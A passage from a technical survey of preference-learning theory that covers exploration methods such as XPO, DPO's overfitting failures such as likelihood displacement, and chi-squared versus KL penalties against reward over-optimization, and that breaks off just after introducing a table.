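The uncertainty in step 3 is $u_t=\|\phi(\pi_1)-\phi(\pi_2)\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, where $\phi(\pi)$ is a policy's average feature vector and $V_t$ adds up the feature differences of earlier pairs, as $n\Sigma_D$ does for a fixed dataset. With high probability the best policy survives step 2, so neither chosen policy can be worse than it by more than about $\kappa\sqrt d\,u_t$. Each comparison also reduces later uncertainty in its direction, which limits the sum of the $u_t^2$ to order $d\log T$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the regret is then of order

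$$\kappa\, d\sqrt{T},$$

up to logarithms and the size of the features and parameter. A remark in the paper has $\sqrt\kappa$ instead, but this omits the theorem's largest term when $\kappa$ is large.

The average shortfall still falls as $1/\sqrt T$, as it does with fixed data, but the guarantee no longer depends on the coverage coefficient. Pessimistic MLE needs about $\kappa^2 d\,C^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is the linear coverage coefficient of the best policy. This algorithm needs about $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$, so choosing the policies improves the guarantee roughly when $C^2$ exceeds $d$.

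Steps 2 and 3 search over all policies. Even with 10 states, two actions and 10 steps, there are about $10^{30}$ ways to assign an action to every state at every step.

### Optimism inside the DPO loss

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, avoid this search with a small change to Online DPO, which repeatedly applies DPO to fresh pairs from the current policy. In their method, XPO, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other, $\tilde y$. After $t$ rounds, the next policy minimizes

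$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

The second sum is the DPO loss. The first lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, which leaves more for other responses. To see why this is optimism, take the policy $\pi_r$ that is best for a reward $r$ under the KL penalty. It satisfies

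$$\beta\log\pi_r(\tilde y\mid x)=\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)+r(x,\tilde y)-\beta\log Z(x),$$

and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest penalized value that any policy can achieve on the prompt under $r$. Minimizing the first sum therefore favours rewards that promise a large improvement over the reference policy's responses.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. The reference policy produces A once in 268,000 responses, and $\beta=0.01$. The best policy under the penalty nearly always produces A and has a value of about 0.875 after the penalty. Online DPO starts from the reference policy, so it almost always compares B with B. Such a pair has the same loss under every policy, so it doesn't change the policy. The chance that A never appears in 134,000 rounds is about 37%. XPO's extra term lowers the probability of B after the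 first round, so XPO soon tries A and gets it judged.

Proposition 2.1 of Xie and colleagues generalizes the example. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a two-response problem on which Online DPO has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 below the best penalized value for $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$ but only six at $\beta=0.05$, so the proven failure is serious only when the penalty is very weak.

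XPO's own guarantee depends on coverability,

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\inf_{\mu}\ \sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sup_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where $\Pi$ is the class of policies the learner can output. This measures all-policy coverage by the best possible sampling distribution $\mu$, which the learner doesn't need to know. In the example, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, while the coverage coefficient for always writing A is 268,000. But if $\Pi$ includes a million policies that each nearly always write a different response to the same prompt, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about a million. For a language model it could be as large as the number of possible responses, unless the policies in the class overlap heavily.

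Theorem 3.1 assumes that $\Pi$ contains the best penalized policy and that $\beta|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$ never exceeds $V$. If total rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the best policy from the $T$ rounds has a penalized shortfall of at most order

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}.$$

The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so it remains useful for weak penalties. But the number of comparisons grows exponentially with reward size, through a factor of $e^{4R}$ that is about 490 million at $R=5$. SE-POPO later replaced this factor with a polynomial under its own assumptions.

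The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimizer. The extra term makes the objective non-convex, even when the implied reward is linear in fixed features. Xie and colleagues expect the optimization to get harder as $\beta$ falls, which is also when exploration should help most. In their proof-of-concept experiment, XPO matched other DPO variants with less preference data, but in the later SE-POPO experiments it barely beat iterative DPO on held-out prompts.

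### Random noise instead of a bonus

*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) makes exploration computationally efficient in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The uncertainty about a trajectory depends on the sum of its features, so it doesn't split into a separate uncertainty for each step. This rules out dynamic programming, the standard way to find the best policy by working backwards from the last step.

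Wu and Sun's algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the fitted reward parameter, with more noise in directions that the comparisons cover poorly. The noisy parameter still gives an ordinary reward for each step, so dynamic programming works. The noise sometimes makes policies with uncertain rewards look best, and the algorithm then tries them. It adds similar noise to its estimates of future reward because the transitions are also unknown. According to Wu and Sun, no earlier method for learning from preferences had both sublinear worst-case regret and polynomial running time, even for small finite problems.

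Each round compares a trajectory from the latest policy with one from the previous round's policy. They come from different policies because two trajectories from one nearly deterministic policy would often be almost identical. The comparison policy is updated each round because a fixed one would become too weak as the learner improved.

The algorithm asks an annotator to compare two trajectories only if two independently drawn rewards disagree about the reward gap between them by more than $\varepsilon$ on average. For Gaussian noise of scale $s$, this average disagreement is about $1.13\,s$ times the pair's uncertainty, using the measure that Pacchiano and colleagues maximize. The squared uncertainties of judged pairs sum to order $d$, so the algorithm asks at most about $ds^2/\varepsilon^2$ questions, up to logarithmic factors, however many rounds it runs. Raising $\varepsilon$ reduces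 the number of questions but leaves more errors uncorrected.

XPO allows general policy classes but requires solving a hard optimization problem. Wu and Sun solve the optimization problem only when the features are fixed and known. For nonlinear classes, they use Thompson sampling, which draws a reward and a transition model from posterior distributions. The guarantee for this method holds on average over a prior distribution, not in the worst case, and the posteriors may be difficult to compute.

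### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu and colleagues also proved that an online learner with a KL penalty needs neither a bonus nor noise. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. The learner refits the reward by maximum likelihood, and the next policy maximizes the fitted reward minus the penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, the total shortfall in penalized value is at most of order

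$$e^{1/\beta}\,d_E\,\log(MT/\delta),$$

where $d_E$ is a version of the eluder dimension and $M$ is the number of candidate rewards. This grows with $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

Optimism is unnecessary for the same reason that pessimism is unnecessary offline. The penalty keeps the probability of each response within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its probability under the reference policy. Because the reference policy generates half of the compared responses, the comparisons eventually cover every candidate policy. Relying on this coverage introduces the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ into the guarantee, which weakens it.

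The logarithm arises because, near the maximum of the penalized objective, a small reward error lowers the objective roughly in proportion to the error's square. Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference policy produces each half the time, and $\beta=1$. An error of 0.2 in their estimated reward gap lowers the objective by 0.005, while an error of 0.1 lowers it by 0.00125. Squared errors add up much more slowly over the rounds than the errors themselves. The same property gives fast offline rates under a KL penalty.

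The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2.7 at $\beta=1$, 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$, and about $10^{43}$ at $\beta=0.01$. This is consistent with Proposition 2.1 because, under both results, greedy sampling can eventually succeed, but the number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially with $1/\beta$. In the example with A and B, greedy sampling also compares B with B repeatedly.

Wu and colleagues' simulations used six actions and $\beta=1$. Regret grew at about the same rate with and without optimism, though greedy sampling ended with slightly more. These simulations can't show whether optimism helps when the penalty is weak, because the factor in question was only 2.7.

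Their theorem also covers preferences that no reward can reproduce, such as cyclic ones. The target is then an equilibrium policy, which no other policy can beat on average once the KL penalties are included. Greedy sampling again has logarithmic regret, with the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$.

### Labelling a fixed pool

When the responses already exist, the learner can only choose which pairs to label. Classical experimental designs favour pairs whose reward gaps have wide confidence intervals. Zhao and Jun aim to order every pair in the pool correctly. They point out that a wide interval may lie entirely above zero, which already makes the better response clear, while a narrow interval that contains zero leaves the order unsettled.

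If the true parameter were known, their design would split the labels between pairs so as to minimize

$$\max_{z}\frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{\langle\theta^*,z\rangle^2},$$

where $z$ is a pair's feature difference, $\lambda$ gives each pair's share of the labels, and $H(\lambda)$ is the data covariance weighted by the slope of the link function. The minimum, $\rho^*$, measures how hard this particular pool is. The actual algorithm estimates $\theta^*$ in rounds and stops trying to resolve pairs whose order is clear. At the end, it collects new labels for all the selected pairs, because its confidence bound doesn't allow earlier answers to influence the choice of pairs.

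Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed is of order $\rho^*$ plus terms for estimating the parameter well enough to use the design. The $\rho^*$ term is within a factor of $\kappa/8$ of a lower bound. This factor is about 19 when the largest gap is 5 and 2,800 when it is 10. The other terms make the guarantee unusable for language models. With 4,096 features, the warm-up phase alone needs more than 20 billion labels, before including the logarithmic factor in its formula.

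Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler rule, which labels the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{half-width of the confidence interval}-|\text{estimated reward gap}|.$$

Suppose one of $d$ unrelated pairs has a reward gap of $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval needs order $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, because it keeps shrinking every interval until it has settled the hardest pair. The new rule needs order $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the new rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

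But at $\varepsilon=0.01$, nearly all the labels are used to decide between responses that are almost equally good, where the wrong choice loses little. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all responses instead of only finding the best one, but they leave open how this affects the fine-tuned model.

### Best-of-N data

Developers often collect preference data by having a model write $N$ responses and a judge pick the best. They then pair the winner with a random response from the same group or with the worst one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies what a Bradley–Terry fit learns from any given distribution of chosen and rejected responses. In this framework, two quantities govern the sample complexity. The margin is the gap between two responses under the reward that the fit would recover from unlimited data. A large margin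 means that the fitted reward can be quite wrong and still order the pair correctly. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs constrain the gaps on test pairs:

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{r,r'}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\text{gap under }r-\text{gap under }r')^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test pairs}}\big[(\text{gap under }r-\text{gap under }r')^2\big]}.$$

It is essentially the inverse of a squared coverage coefficient.

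Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, apply the framework to a judge who never makes mistakes. The analysis is simplest if the rejected response is a separate draw from the model. The fit then recovers the logarithm of how much more often a response is chosen than rejected. If each individual response is rare, the recovered gap between $y$ and $y'$ is

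$$(N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')},$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of the model's responses that are no better than $y$. The gap between responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles is 0.59 for $N=2$ and 8.8 for $N=16$. The order is right, but the size of the gap depends on $N$ and the percentiles, not on how much better one response is. Raising $N$ from 2 to 16 would affect fine-tuning in the same way as dividing $\beta$ by 15.

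The formula also gives a reason to change which responses the model generates, because the margin between two responses grows when more of the model's responses fall between them in quality. In an experiment with safety data, Pukdee and colleagues improved accuracy by making low-scoring responses more common, while making high-scoring responses more common reduced it substantially.

They argue that a larger $N$ also has a drawback, because connectivity shrinks exponentially as the chosen responses concentrate at the top. Their theorem doesn't show this when the rejected responses are drawn separately, since its upper bound includes a term that doesn't shrink with $N$. If the test pairs are independent draws from the same model, connectivity in this case never falls below about 1/2, because the rejected responses still vary as much as the model's responses do. The argument is stronger for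 best-versus-worst pairs, which rarely include middling responses when $N$ is large.

Saturation is more likely to be a problem when the rejected responses are drawn separately, because mediocre and poor ones both nearly always lose to the best of 16. The accuracy bound of Pukdee and colleagues has an estimation term proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda_{\text{conn}})$, whose constant they treat as fixed. However, the reward class must contain gaps that grow with $N$, so that constant probably grows too.

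In their synthetic experiment, larger $N$ gave better accuracy with few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, $N=2$ was more accurate than $N=8$ by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general prompts, they used an existing reward model as the judge and fitted a linear reward to the fixed features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Using 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, but required generating twice as many responses.

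Using a quarter as many pairs doesn't necessarily save human effort. Pukdee and colleagues say that a tournament finds the best of $N$ responses with about $\log_2N$ comparisons. But $\log_2N$ is the number of rounds, and the tournament takes $N-1$ comparisons. Picking 2,048 winners from groups of 16 would take 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for $N=2$. A larger $N$ saves effort only if people can pick the best of a group much faster than by comparing two responses at a time, which is more plausible for images than for long answers.

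## Why do direct preference objectives such as DPO overfit?

For each comparison, the DPO loss depends only on how much fine-tuning has changed the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. This leads to three failures. The loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, so a single label can drive the rejected response's probability to zero. The loss also doesn't limit the probability of responses that annotators never compared. Finally, the ratio can rise while the preferred response becomes less likely.

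### From a reward to a loss on the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact maximizer of the KL-penalized objective, $\pi_r(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward gap:

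$$g_\pi=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Putting this gap into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the DPO loss, $-\sum_i\log\sigma(g_\pi)$, summed over the comparisons.

DPO fits rewards of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ by maximum likelihood. Rafailov and colleagues show that any reward can be put in this form by shifting it by a constant for each prompt, which changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. If the likelihood has a unique maximizer and the policy class is large enough, DPO returns the same policy as fitting a reward and then optimizing it exactly. But with real preference data, the likelihood often has no finite maximizer, or has infinitely many.

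### One label and an infinite gap

Suppose every label for a pair favours the same response. The loss on that pair is $\log(1+e^{-g_\pi})$, which keeps falling as the gap $g_\pi$ grows and never reaches a minimum. As the gap goes to infinity, the probability of the rejected response goes to zero for any $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the KL penalty therefore weakens as the preferences get closer to deterministic.

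The labels can agree even when people don't. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three labels agree 52% of the time, and a single label always agrees with itself. Suppose A and B are the only responses, the reference policy writes each half the time, and the one label favours A. The fine-tuned policy then writes B this often:

| $\beta$ | DPO, unlimited labels | DPO, one label | IPO, unlimited labels | IPO, one label |
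|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 0 | 49% | 49% |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 43% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 0 | 4.7% | 0.7% |

In the other 20% of cases, the label favours B and DPO eliminates the better response.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three actions and one label per pair, where the first action beat both others and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose the first action, at every penalty strength they tried. They argue that the opposite case is more common in practice. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses never win, and DPO drives their probability to zero. (The dataset printed for their test of this case contains no comparison with the third action, so neither DPO nor IPO could have moved its logit, and a comparison must be missing.)

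Ordinary RLHF fits the same likelihood, so in principle it has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it overfits less because developers regularize the reward model, which then underfits and keeps the reward gaps finite. The theorems for linear rewards keep these gaps finite by assuming a bound on the norm of the parameter vector.

### IPO and its finite target

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability of beating a response drawn from the data. This probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. The resulting loss is

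$$\sum_i\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 .$$

Under IPO, each label pulls the log-ratio towards a finite target, $1/(2\beta)$ above its value in the reference policy, and overshooting the target raises the loss. In the three-action test, the exact IPO solution with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$ gives the actions probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

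IPO's finite target also limits how much it can change the reference policy's ranking of responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the margin $1/(2\beta)$ may be too small to reverse that ranking. With $\beta=0.1$, the target multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred response by 148. If the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one, the fine-tuned policy is still about seven times as likely to produce it.

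IPO also optimizes something different from the reward. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and the distribution of the compared responses. Changing which responses are compared can therefore change the optimum, even with unlimited labels. Suppose the reference policy generates A and C 1% of the time each and B otherwise, and the rewards are 10 for A, 9 for C and 0 for B. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the penalized reward generates A 22,000 times as often as C. If the compared responses come from the reference policy, IPO's optimum generates A only about 5% more often than C, because most comparisons are against B, which both nearly always beat.

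### Probability on responses that nobody compared

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, construct a counterexample with one prompt and three responses. The reference policy writes only $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the best penalized policy $\pi^*$ never writes $y_3$ either. Consider a policy that multiplies both $\pi^*(y_1)$ and $\pi^*(y_2)$ by $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ and gives the remaining probability to $y_3$. Its implied rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both too low by $\delta$, so its typical reward error on the data is only $\delta$. Yet it writes $y_3$ with probability

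$$\pi(y_3)=1-e^{-\delta/\beta},$$

which for $\delta=0.1$ is 10% at $\beta=1$ and 63% at $\beta=0.1$. The KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so the penalized value is $-\infty$.

The DPO loss doesn't keep $\delta$ small. The gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is exactly right for every $\delta$, so a policy that produces $y_3$ 99% of the time also minimizes the expected loss. IPO has the same problem. Song et al. and Gheshlaghi Azar et al. both give examples in which infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss because the comparisons leave out one response.

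The counterexample proves that such policies can fit the data, but not that training finds them. Training starts from the reference policy, and a language model gives every response at least a tiny probability. Still, ordinary training moves probability to uncompared responses. Suppose each response has its own logit, and the reference policy writes the preferred response 1% of the time, the rejected one 90% and an uncompared one 9%. Training raises the preferred response's logit and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. Once each has moved by 2, the preferred response has risen to 26%, but the uncompared one has risen to 32%. Song and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation with 500 unrelated responses. Annotators compared only half of them, and DPO raised the average probability of the other half.

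This movement can be desirable if responses share features. Another of their simulations had 100 responses with 16 features, and 50 of the responses, including the best one, appeared in no comparison. Both DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward made the preferred responses in the data less likely on average and the best response more likely.

Song and colleagues derive different coverage conditions for the two approaches. For DPO, their Theorem 4.1 requires all-policy concentrability, which they call global coverage. If the largest density ratio is $C_{\text{glo}}$, the penalized shortfall is of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implied reward on the reference policy's responses. Adding a chi-squared penalty to DPO weakens this requirement.

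Their Theorem 4.2 concerns online RLHF, which they define as fitting a reward to the same fixed comparisons and then training on fresh samples from the policy, without new labels. If the fitted reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, the fine-tuned policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$. Coverage is then needed only for policies within that KL divergence of the reference policy, and the coverage coefficient for those policies replaces $C_{\text{glo}}$ in the bound.

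When every response has nonzero reference probability, this separation is less sharp than it looks. Suppose $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, which allows a KL divergence of 20, and a response has a reference probability of $10^{-30}$. A policy within that divergence can give the response a probability of about 0.3, so the local coefficient is about $3\times10^{29}$, close to the global coefficient of $10^{30}$. As in the guarantees of Wu and colleagues, the limit on the reward bounds the density ratio directly, here by $e^{2R'/\beta}$, or about $5\times10^8$. RLHF's advantage in this comparison comes from the bounded reward, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way without it.

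HyPO, a hybrid method, adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled responses. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from DPO's 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls but the preferred responses become less likely on average. If each response had its own logit, training on a single pair could only make the preferred response more likely. A transformer instead computes the logit of a token $z$ as the inner product of a hidden state $h$, which summarizes the text so far, and the token's vector $W_z$. Training on a pair of single-token responses, with $y^+$ preferred to $y^-$, moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$.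 This changes the logits of all tokens and raises them most for tokens whose vectors point in that direction.

As a simplified example, suppose the token vectors are fixed and one coordinate, representing agreement, is $+1$ for "Yes", $-1$ for "No" and $-2$ for "Never", while the tokens hardly differ in the others. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state towards agreement, which makes "Yes" more likely relative to "No". If the starting probabilities are 10% for "Yes", 85% for "No" and 5% for "Never", moving the hidden state by 2 in this direction changes them to 86%, 13% and 0.1%. The loss still falls, because the ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen more than sevenfold.

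Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and averaged the largest fall over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Training preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes", "No" with a leading space |
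| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |

The fall is harmless in the third row because the model's answer still agrees. The other rows show that the probability can move to a token with the opposite meaning.

For longer responses, the theory tracks the sums of the hidden states along the preferred and the rejected response, $H^+$ and $H^-$. Razin and colleagues derive a score for how much a pair contributes to displacement,

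$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2,$$

which is high when the two responses have similar hidden states. The derivation treats hidden states as freely adjustable and drops some coefficients, so it needed an empirical test. They trained models on sets of 512 comparisons with different scores, and sets with higher scores always produced larger falls. Edit distance, an earlier proposal for measuring similarity, didn't predict the falls.

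In one safety experiment, displacement made models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. The researchers sampled two responses to each prompt from a model that already refused most of them, and labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO then reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores prevented the drop. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term that raises the probability of preferred responses also prevented it, but improved refusal rates less.

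### What more data, early stopping and a bounded loss can fix

| Failure | More comparisons | Early stopping | Bounded target (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite gap from unanimous labels | Help if labels on the same or similar responses disagree | Limits the gap | Cures it |
| Probability on uncompared responses | Help if they include those responses or share features with them | Limits the movement | Doesn't cure it |
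| Fall in the preferred response's probability | Can make it worse | Limits the fall, and the learning too | Doesn't cure it |

Labeling the same pair repeatedly quickly makes an infinite gap unlikely, because the gap is infinite only when all the labels agree. If the true preference is 80%, ten labels all agree 11% of the time, and twenty all agree 1% of the time. But language-model datasets mostly grow by adding new prompts with one label each. If the model can fit each pair separately, every new prompt adds another infinite gap.

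Early stopping works because the gradient on a pair shrinks as the pair's gap grows. With separate logits, the gap grows only with the logarithm of training time, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to it. The effect on the policy depends on $\beta$, since the same increase multiplies the odds against the rejected response by 10 at $\beta=1$ and by $10^{10}$ at $\beta=0.1$. The stopping time therefore acts as an implicit penalty strength in addition to $\beta$.

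Stopping early can't preserve useful learning while preventing displacement, because the preferred response can start losing probability at the first step. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO, which sets a finite target but only for the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. They prove that extra training pairs can lower a preferred response's probability further, even when those pairs don't contradict that preference.

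### What recent bounds for DPO cover

Combining Theorem 4.1 of Song and colleagues with the usual bound for maximum likelihood gives an upper bound on DPO's shortfall of order $C_{\text{glo}}\,\kappa\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. Here $\kappa$ must cover the gaps implied by every candidate policy. If the class allows infinite gaps, $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous, so a guarantee of this kind must assume that the first failure does not occur.

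*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) bounds the reward-gap error of a modified version of DPO for finite sets of prompts and responses. The bound on the average squared error scales with $e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2/n$, where $R$ is the largest reward, $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of prompts, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of responses and $n$ is the number of comparisons. With $R=5$, 1,000 prompts and 100 responses to each, reducing this expression to 0.01 takes about 150 billion comparisons. The bound assumes no generalization between prompts, so it is not very informative about language models.

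In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) treat DPO as a classification problem. They measure contextual preference accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. If the policy's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by $\Delta$, its accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\Delta}$ below the best possible. This bound guarantees accuracy within 5 percentage points of the best only if the excess loss is at most 0.00125.

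A finite-sample bound for neural networks with clipped scores has three parts. A larger network reduces the approximation error and more data reduces the estimation error, but the third part depends on how far people's preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. The measure of this departure is the sum of the preference log-odds around a triangle of responses (A over B, B over C and C over A). The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when a Bradley–Terry reward exists. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, the preferences contain no cycle but the sum is 1, because Bradley–Terry would require A to beat C 88% of the time.

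Clipping the scores rules out infinite gaps, but high accuracy doesn't rule out the other two failures. In Song and colleagues' example, the policy that writes the uncompared response 63% of the time has the best possible accuracy, because it gets the gap between the compared responses exactly right. Wills and colleagues note that both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio improves, and they don't present accuracy as a measure of the quality of the model's responses.

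## Which penalties provably prevent over-optimization of a learned reward?

Over-optimization means that the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. A penalty on the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy provably limits it, in the sense that the learned policy competes with every policy that the data cover well. The usual KL penalty gives no such guarantee, because it puts too small a penalty on moving probability to rare responses, whose rewards are the least certain. Huang and colleagues prove that the KL penalty is too weak to serve as a practical form of pessimism, which is how Zhu and colleagues interpreted it when they introduced pessimistic MLE in 2023. The KL penalty does speed up learning when staying close to the reference policy is itself one of the developer's goals.

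### What each divergence charges for a rare response

Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right],$$

averaged over prompts. It equals $(\mathcal C^\pi-1)/2$, where $\mathcal C^\pi$ is the coverage coefficient. If $\varepsilon$ is the typical error in the fitted reward gaps, the earlier coverage inequality therefore says that the fit can overestimate a policy, relative to the reference policy, by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

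Suppose there are two responses, and the reference policy writes the rare one 0.1% of the time. The last column sets $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Share of the rare response in the new policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.041 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 4.9 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 125 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 500 | 2.2 |

Making the rare response a thousand times rarer would only double the KL divergence in the last row, but it would multiply the possible overestimate by about 32 and the chi-squared divergence by a thousand.

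Suppose the fitted reward scores the rare response 2.24 higher than the common one, although the two are equally good. With $\beta=0.2$, the policy produces the rare response 98.6% of the time under a KL penalty and 1.2% of the time under a chi-squared penalty. Raising $\beta$ to 0.9 lowers the KL policy's rate to 1.2% as well, but it also limits real improvement. When two responses are equally common and their true rewards differ by 1, the policy with the stronger KL penalty picks the better one only 75% of the time, while the chi-squared policy with $\beta=0.2$ always picks it.

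### Data on which every KL penalty does badly

Huang and colleagues turn this into a counterexample with four responses and two candidate rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward under $r_1$ (true) | Reward under $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | $1/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $a_1$ | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3$ | $(n-2)/(2n)$ | 0 | 0 |

For large $n$, there is about a 13% chance that none of the $n$ comparisons includes $a_1$ or $a_2$. The two rewards then have the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood may return $r_2$. The proof assumes this unfavourable choice, but choosing between the two at random would only halve the probability of failure.

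No method can find $a_1$ from such data. A cautious method can still choose $a_0$, which makes up half the data and has reward 1/2 under both reward functions. With a KL penalty and $\beta$ at or below $1/(2\log n)$, the policy instead gives $a_2$ at least about as much probability as $a_0$. Below that threshold, every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, becomes less likely than under the reference policy. Fitting $r_2$ and optimizing it under the penalty gives the same policy as DPO here, so DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses in this way as well as through the hidden-state effect that Razin and colleagues found.

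The KL penalty works on this prompt if $\beta$ is larger. At $\beta=1/\log n$, the loss against $a_0$ is only about $1/\sqrt n$. To handle larger $\beta$, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt in their appendix with the same reference probabilities, where $a_0$ is better than the rest by only $\log 2/(2\log n)$. If $\beta$ is large enough for the first prompt, the penalty is too strong for the policy to exploit this small advantage. For any $\beta$, the average loss over the two prompts is then at least a constant or of order $1/\log n$.

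The table below shows the losses, calculated directly, when the fit returns the wrong reward. The last column uses Huang and colleagues' proposed penalty, which adds the two divergences.

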